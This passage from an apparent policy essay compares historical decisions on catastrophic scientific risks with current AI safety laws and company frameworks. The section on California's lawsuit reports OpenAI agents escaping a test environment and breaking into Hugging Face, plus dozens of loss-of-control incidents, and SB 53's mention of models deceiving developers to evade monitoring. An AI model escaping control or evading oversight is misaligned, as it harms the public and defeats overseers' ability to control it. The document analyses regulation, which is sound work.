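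Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. A fire spreads only if each heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, electrons turn much of the energy into radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and heating the nitrogen nuclei alone would take about a million times the energy that Trinity released.

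The last paragraphs of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" are less confident than the rest of the paper. As quoted by the historian Alex Wellerstein on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they mention a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and call further work highly desirable. Other physicists repeated the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and also concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require twenty times their actual deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested was about 50 megatons.

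In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago part of the bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air or sea was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

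Neither figure comes from the physics. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no estimate of the risk in the 1946 report and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. The sources therefore suggest that Compton made the remark fourteen years after the test, but they don't show that anyone used the figure as a limit before the test.

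A limit of three in a million would have been lenient, since with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 it implies roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, but Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity. The scientists went ahead because they were convinced the mechanism could not work, and no outside body checked their reasoning. Teller admitted in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

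### Colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists at Berkeley held an even more private review in January 1978. Seven scientists met for a day and a half and unanimously concluded that the Bevalac accelerator could not create superdense matter that would swallow the Earth. Joseph Kapusta's *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reprints their one-page paper. The laboratory director's office had no record of the paper when Kapusta asked for it.

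The next review was public. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Newspapers reported a physicist's remark that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that such strangelets were very unlikely to exist, that the collider was a poor way to make them, and that a positively charged one would be harmless because nuclei would repel it.

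The panel also drew evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The panel estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at energies typical of an earlier accelerator, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. For another feared disaster, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, the panel compared RHIC with about 10⁴⁷ similar collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10⁴⁷ gives a chance of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

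The Moon's survival is weaker evidence about strangelets, because a cosmic ray that hits a stationary target leaves fast-moving debris, which might break up before it could grow. Two beams that meet head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a paper by Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, therefore uses cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and blow them apart, so the number of exploding stars puts an upper limit on how often collisions can produce them.

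Each argument gives an upper bound, the largest risk consistent with what astronomers see. The bounds below cover RHIC's planned ten years, and the last column shows each bound multiplied by a population of six billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, more cautious | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
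| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Kent stresses that these are bounds and that the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. He thinks it is clear that no politician would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven panel first said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase and wrote that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It relied instead on the theoretical arguments and saw no reason to delay the collider.

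Even the published bounds may be too low. They are set at the risk for which the Moon would have suffered one fatal strangelet on average, but at that risk it would still have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of suffering none. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires an average of three, since e⁻³ is about 5%, and that would triple all the lunar bounds.

Kent tried to work out an acceptable bound on the risk. British rules on nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million a year. If each death counts the same however many people die at once, the limit for killing six billion is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting 10¹⁷ future lives lowers it to 10⁻²². Some people at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids, which may threaten extinction about once in a billion years. Kent replied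 that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

His limits are so low that no count of lunar collisions could show that an experiment meets them, but he doesn't conclude that physics must stop. He thinks more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments could have reduced the bounds greatly, and he wants people without a stake in an experiment to agree on an acceptable risk well before it begins.

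### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bostrom's allowance for a forecaster's mistakes matters most when the calculated risk is tiny, as it is for the colliders. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it into a formula. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million. That chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. According to one statistical model of biomedical journals, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if editors and readers checked them all as closely as those in the top journals.

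The flaw may be in the theory, the model that applies it or the arithmetic. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars takes about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall, far more than the two-in-100-million risk that the argument was meant to establish.

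Physicists found a gap in the collider arguments after RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, observed that people can only live on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us even if most planets had been destroyed. They used the ages of planets to correct for this and concluded that natural catastrophes of this type happen at most once in a billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, disputes both that conclusion and the accelerator risk of 10⁻¹² a year that they derived from it.

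Critics feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, those made by cosmic rays should still be electrically charged, and the Earth and Sun, which have survived, would have stopped them. If they were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues praise the way each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails.

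They still thought the case incomplete. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for that figure. This gap doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. Even if a proof of safety is flawed, a disaster can happen only if it is physically possible, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of that. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A physicist can hardly be confident enough in any argument to justify such a number.

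### Posner's estimate

Richard Posner, an American judge and economist, tried to settle the RHIC question by cost-benefit analysis in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Edward Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years and its cost at $1.7 billion. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits have a present value of about $2.1 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $400 million.

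He then counted six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future people, and valued each life at only $50,000 because he thought that people largely ignore tiny risks. This put the cost of the end of the world at $600 trillion. With a one-in-10-million chance each year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade. Including this loss, the collider's costs exceed its benefits by $100 million.

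| Change to Posner's figures | Present cost of the risk | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Risk of 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | +$390 million |
| Each life worth $2 million | $20 billion | about −$20 billion |
| Benefits of $200 million a year, risk ignored | none | about zero |

Parson concludes that defensible changes to the figures can reverse the answer, and that people would tend to decide on other grounds and pick the figures afterwards. Posner also made a mistake at the start by treating one in 10 million as an estimate of the risk, when he had chosen it from between two groups' upper bounds. When Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, asked Harvard physicists about the figure, they said the risk was effectively zero, and one said that risk-benefit analysis is useful only if there is a risk.

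Posner also proposed a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous experiments, but Congress did not create one. The board would have required researchers to convince someone other than their own colleagues, even if it never calculated a probability.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have more often restricted themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. Paul Berg had planned an experiment of this kind, but in July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest gene-splicing experiments. Researchers complied, although no law required them to.

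About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to replace the moratorium with rules. They matched the precautions to the apparent hazard. Low-risk work needed ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They postponed a few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made these rules binding conditions for its grants in 1976.

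Nobody estimated the probability of an epidemic, but the NIH did use a numerical limit for containment. In one class of weakened bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Researchers could test that in a few weeks, whereas they couldn't test a probability of disaster.

Scientists also gathered evidence under the rules. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, but the bacteria almost never infected the mice. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Asilomar is a good precedent for temporary strict rules, but biologists could study the hazard safely in small steps, whereas a single strangelet would have killed everyone before anyone could revise the rules.

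### Pathogens that people make more dangerous

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

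In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu and old vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make flu or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such projects one by one. Applicants had to show that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered its replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this type until the new rules were ready. The rules were due within 120 days but missed that deadline, and the suspension continued into 2026.

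In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for a year on such a flu virus had between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, with 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, he would expect this less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier's depends on multiplying the success rates of many safeguards, so the chance of a mistake in that multiplication is much larger than the probability he calculated.

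The US government paused the work, resumed it and paused it again, and no new estimate of the risk explains these changes. Laboratory accidents prompted the first pause. A new president ordered the second after years of argument over whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory. Both pauses applied only to federally funded work, so privately funded laboratories could continue.

### Mirror bacteria

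Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for instance, are made of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, and some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole mirror-image bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building one. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making mirror cells.

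Immune systems recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through soil, plants, animals and people. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away and would take a large effort. They recommended that nobody try to build one, and that funders not support the work, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

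The scientists who warned against creating mirror cells gave no probability of catastrophe, but no other group in these cases so clearly put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed. Their proposal would disrupt little current work, since researchers could still make mirror-image drugs and no working laboratory would have to close. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to draw the line, and a UNESCO bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium. The hardest case is mirror ribosomes, which are mirror-image versions of the machinery cells use to make proteins. They would be useful for making drugs but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. So far, restraint depends mainly on promises by scientists and funders.

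### What the strict cases have in common

| Case | Who had to show what | Number used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Project physicists satisfied themselves that ignition couldn't happen | None that guided the decision | The test went ahead |
| RHIC and LHC | Physicists argued for safety, and no outside body had to approve | Upper bounds, with no agreed limit | No restriction |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers had to contain the organisms | One in 100 million, for weakened bacteria | Brief moratorium, graded rules, then exemptions |
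| Enhanced pathogens | Since 2017, applicants for federal money had to justify the risk | Estimates that differ by millions | Funding pauses, lifted and reimposed |
| Mirror bacteria | Anyone who wants to build one must show that it is safe | None | A call not to build one |

The strictness of these responses followed three things more closely than any stated probability: whether specialists found the mechanism of harm plausible, whether people could undo the damage, and how much people would lose by abstaining. Many biologists find the danger from mirror life plausible, and mirror organisms would be almost impossible to recall but are easy to give up, so the response is strict. The danger from recombinant DNA also seemed plausible, but biologists could contain it and expected great benefits from the research, so they chose graded rules.

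The accelerators don't fit this pattern well. The destruction of the Earth would have been irreversible, and by Posner's figures abstaining would have cost a few hundred million dollars a year, less than many public projects. Two of the three factors therefore favoured a strict response, but RHIC and the LHC ran without restriction. Specialists seem to judge plausibility first, and if they think a mechanism is impossible, they hardly consider how bad or how avoidable the disaster would be.

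Whether a disaster is plausible is partly a question of probability, since physicists who call a disaster impossible are giving it a very low credence. But among the hazards judged plausible, a higher estimate of risk didn't lead to stricter rules. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of up to one in 1,000 per laboratory each year led to no lasting ban on flu experiments, while biologists accepted a call to abandon mirror bacteria that gave no estimate. Flu researchers had laboratories, grants and a medical case for continuing, and almost nobody depended on mirror cells.

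The test of whether a risk is credible enough to consider also depends on who applies it. The colliders' safety reviewers were mostly physicists who wanted the results, whereas several of the scientists who warned about mirror life were giving up their own research. That makes their warning more credible, though not necessarily right. Hubinger's warning likewise came from inside the field, and enough specialists share his worry about AI for it to pass the test that the worry about strangelets failed. But abstaining from AI would mean giving up far more than abstaining from mirror bacteria, and one laboratory's decision to abstain would not stop its rivals.

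## Rules for advanced AI compared with the stated estimates

Step 3 of the charge of inconsistency is that people with high estimates favour or follow rules weaker than the hazard calls for. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws requires a developer to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a set figure, as an aircraft manufacturer must for a catastrophic failure. Most require a company to publish its safety procedures and follow them. The United States government has also blocked or limited particular models, but it has not published the standard it applied.

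### Three state laws with one definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they recognise dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply and how they respond to incidents. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

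The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. A company's duties would be the same for a risk of about 50 deaths as for a risk of extinction, which would kill about 160 million times as many people. The legislators wrote in the preamble that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but none of the law's duties becomes stricter as the probability of catastrophe rises.

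Each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that openly tolerated a 10% risk of extinction would arguably comply if it described its approach honestly and kept to it. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with the heavier duties. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to make vague promises.

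New York and Illinois have copied most of this, including the definition of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. A large developer will need to file a statement before it can build or run a frontier model in New York, but this requirement falls short of a licence because the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts.

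Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028 an independent auditor will check every year whether each large developer has substantially complied with the law. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls but, unlike a British nuclear inspector, does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

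California's first big case against an AI developer over a loss of control relies on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, and mentions none under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has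 ruled on the claims.

SB 53's definitions may explain why the state used older laws instead. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if its conduct shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the 80 incidents probably met neither condition. Under the older laws, the state is seeking only $2,500 per violation, but it also wants injunctions, which could restrict OpenAI's testing much more than a fine would.

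### The European Union and Washington

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as Koessler and colleagues explain. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act also requires the codes of practice for these duties to contain measures proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. This requirement is closer to what the critics want than anything in the American state laws, although the Act does not specify what probability is too high.

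The Act also has much larger penalties. From August 2026, the text as adopted allows the European Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has a narrower purpose. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it directs the Treasury and two security agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of models that score above a certain level may then give the government early access for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order might not cover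 a model that is poor at hacking but likely to escape human control.

In practice the government has gone much further. Within days of the order it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the ban chaotic. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In late June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

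These interventions are the strictest American measures so far, and on a scale from disclosure to a ban they come close to licensing. They are evidence against the claim that all AI rules are mild, but they provide little evidence that strictness follows the estimates of catastrophe. The order concerns cyberattacks, and without a published standard nobody outside the government can check whether a restriction was proportionate to the risk.

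| Rule | In force | Trigger | Main requirement | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | Same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same, plus registration and yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
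| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 10²⁵ calculations | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary early access | None |

Congress has passed no equivalent law. In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would require audits every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. Trahan is now rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)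 report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the danger that most worries Coxon and Hubinger.

Current law is thus less strict than what some people with high estimates say they want. Amodei's June proposal, which would require testing and let the government block releases, goes beyond all three state laws. For him, step 3 depends on whether that proposal is strict enough for a 25% risk.

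### Safeguards that follow capabilities

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic has described its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as proportionate because the safeguards become stricter as models become more capable. One threshold is the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that reaches it needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic applied this protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

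The company didn't need a probability of disaster to make that decision. If Amodei lowered his 25% estimate to 2%, or raised it to 60%, the policy would require the same safeguards for the same model. The safeguards are proportionate to what a model can do, not to the probability of harm, the expected loss or the reduction in risk that they achieve.

Under a much stricter earlier version of this commitment, Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it has a significant lead over its rivals.

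SB 53 would not have prevented this change. California can enforce a company's published framework only until the company replaces it, and the company may do so as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies have a reasonable basis for preferring capability thresholds. They can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but to estimate the risk they would also need to know how many people want to make a weapon, how competent those people are and how well the authorities would respond. Koessler and colleagues call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk. Computing power is a cruder proxy because it only roughly predicts capabilities, but a company knows how much it will use before training begins. That makes it useful for deciding which models to examine, and the American and European laws use it this way.

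A hypothetical example shows how much a change in capability can differ from the resulting change in risk. Suppose 20 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 0.2%. If a government lets a new model add at most 0.1 percentage points to that risk, the model may raise each person's chance to at most 1.5 in 10,000. A company could turn this limit into a capability threshold by testing whether the model raises novices' chance of success by more than half.

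If safeguards blocked 90% of the help the model could give, the threshold for its help before safeguards could safely be ten times as high. But if 200 people a year were trying instead of 20, the original threshold would let the model add a full percentage point to the risk. A company that knows only its test results can't tell which situation it is in.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

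In the example, the permitted increase of 0.1 percentage points is a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated risk itself. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capabilities, by estimated risk or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues found that companies appeared to have no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. When setting capability thresholds, companies mostly asked whether a model could cause a disaster and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make the thresholds too lenient, but also too strict, since a dangerous capability may do little harm if nobody who would misuse it can access the model.

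The main argument for risk thresholds is that they measure what the public cares about. They also allow comparisons between hazards. If a company sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately, it may accept far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. A risk threshold lets a government leave the choice of safeguards to companies, so the rule doesn't go out of date when somebody invents a better safeguard. It also obliges people to act on an estimate, unlike a p(doom) given in an interview.

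The main argument against tying AI rules to risk estimates is that the estimates are unreliable, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also stress. This is partly because the relevant information is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on terrorists. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so someone has to decide which of its many effects to include. Because companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the forecast among several assessors. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much a model helps with planning, another with obtaining the pathogen and another with releasing it, so that no assessor could easily steer the total.

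"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends setting risk thresholds first, using them to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. A risk threshold should inform the decision without settling it. For example, exceeding one might oblige a company to notify its regulator or commission more tests. This seems the best use of poor estimates, but a company could exceed the threshold and still go ahead with the model.

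*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists what remains unresolved for advanced AI at each stage of ordinary risk management, including how to set criteria and decide which risks to accept. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging AI safety practices don't fit established methods and may even undermine them. They also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A risk estimate that omits these scenarios will be too low, even if the company calculates the rest carefully.

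### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the amount a model adds to the total risk. It is the obvious measure for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because both would exist without AI. In the example, the model's marginal risk was 0.1 percentage points and the total was 0.3%. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths kills far more people than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

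The rules leave open what the increase in risk should be measured against. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If each company compares its model with the world just before its release, all five meet the government's limit, and the yearly risk rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. If each company instead compares with a world without AI, the second model already exceeds the limit.

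The stricter baseline has a drawback too. Blocking a second model that only matched the first would hardly protect anybody, because an attacker could use the first. Companies might also include in the baseline the models they expect their rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

Under California's SB 53, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use this exception if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The exception covers only information, so it doesn't apply to risks from a model acting on its own.

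Koessler and colleagues see less need for a baseline when AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control. Hubinger's 10% estimate concerns a danger of this type, because without AI the probability that AI kills everyone is zero. His figure can therefore be compared directly with the limits for other industries.

### A hundred times the nuclear limit

Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction in ten years equals about 1.05% a year, and since everybody would die, that is also each person's yearly risk of death. This is about 105 times the British upper limit of one in 10,000 for a member of the public near a nuclear site, and more than 10,000 times the broadly acceptable level of one in a million.

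The other estimates can be converted in the same way, except for Amodei's 25%, because it has no deadline and includes outcomes in which most people survive. The table's figure for the expert panel is calculated for a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the smallest disaster the panel's forecast covers.

| Estimate | Yearly risk of death for each person | Compared with the upper limit | Compared with the broadly acceptable level |
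|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 times | 10,500 times |
| The 1% that Hinton calls foolish, taken over ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Expert panel, 2% by 2050 | 1 in 12,000 | 0.8 times | 80 times |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 times | 50 times |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is well above the level at which a British nuclear operator could stop looking for improvements. Applying the same duty to AI would go further than SB 53, under which a company that keeps its own promises has no general duty to look for more safeguards. The gap between AI rules and nuclear rules therefore doesn't depend on accepting a high estimate.

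The multiple of a hundred depends heavily on the choice of limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British officials considered a yearly probability above one in 10,000 unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss officials set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at one in a billion. Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times the British limit and 10 million times the Swiss one, for an accident that would kill eight million times as many people.

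### What the comparison leaves out

Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% estimate the way an inspector can check a reactor's figures. The estimate might be much too high, but it would have to be more than 100 times too high for the risk to fall within the upper limit.

Benefits matter more. The British limit is for a risk that people tolerate in return for electricity, which they can also get from gas or wind. Maritime regulators adjust for benefits by using airline revenue to estimate aviation's social benefit per death, then applying the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because company revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances. In Jones's model, even the most cautious people would accept the 10% risk that Hubinger estimates if AI also halved the death rate, so for them a limit of one in 10,000 a year would be far too strict.

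A nuclear limit applies to a single site, but no single company causes the whole risk from advanced AI. If ten laboratories each caused a tenth of Hubinger's 1.05%, each would still be about ten times over the limit, and it would take 105 equal laboratories for each one to meet it. But the risk probably can't be split up this simply. As with a pause in one country, closing one laboratory might hardly change the risk if others could build the same system, so a licensing authority that assessed each company's marginal risk might approve all of them.

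The yearly average also doesn't show when the danger would arise. Since Hubinger's estimate mostly concerns future systems, today's models might meet the nuclear limit while a later one exceeded it by a factor of far more than a hundred. A nuclear operator needs a safety case before starting a reactor, but under SB 53 a company needs no permission to train a model and may publish its risk summary on the day of release. If AI systems began to build their own successors inside a laboratory, the state might learn of it only from the company's confidential quarterly summary.

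## Reasons to hold a high estimate and favour milder rules

Hardly anyone with a high estimate thinks laws like California's are enough, but many want something well short of a ban. Some accept the risk for the sake of AI's benefits. Others argue that dangerous work would move to rivals, that early rules would target the wrong dangers, that strict rules can't pass, that a private estimate can't justify public coercion, or that regulators would become dangerous themselves. These five arguments can all be consistent with a high estimate, but some do much less to justify milder rules than their proponents think.

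### Rivals would carry on

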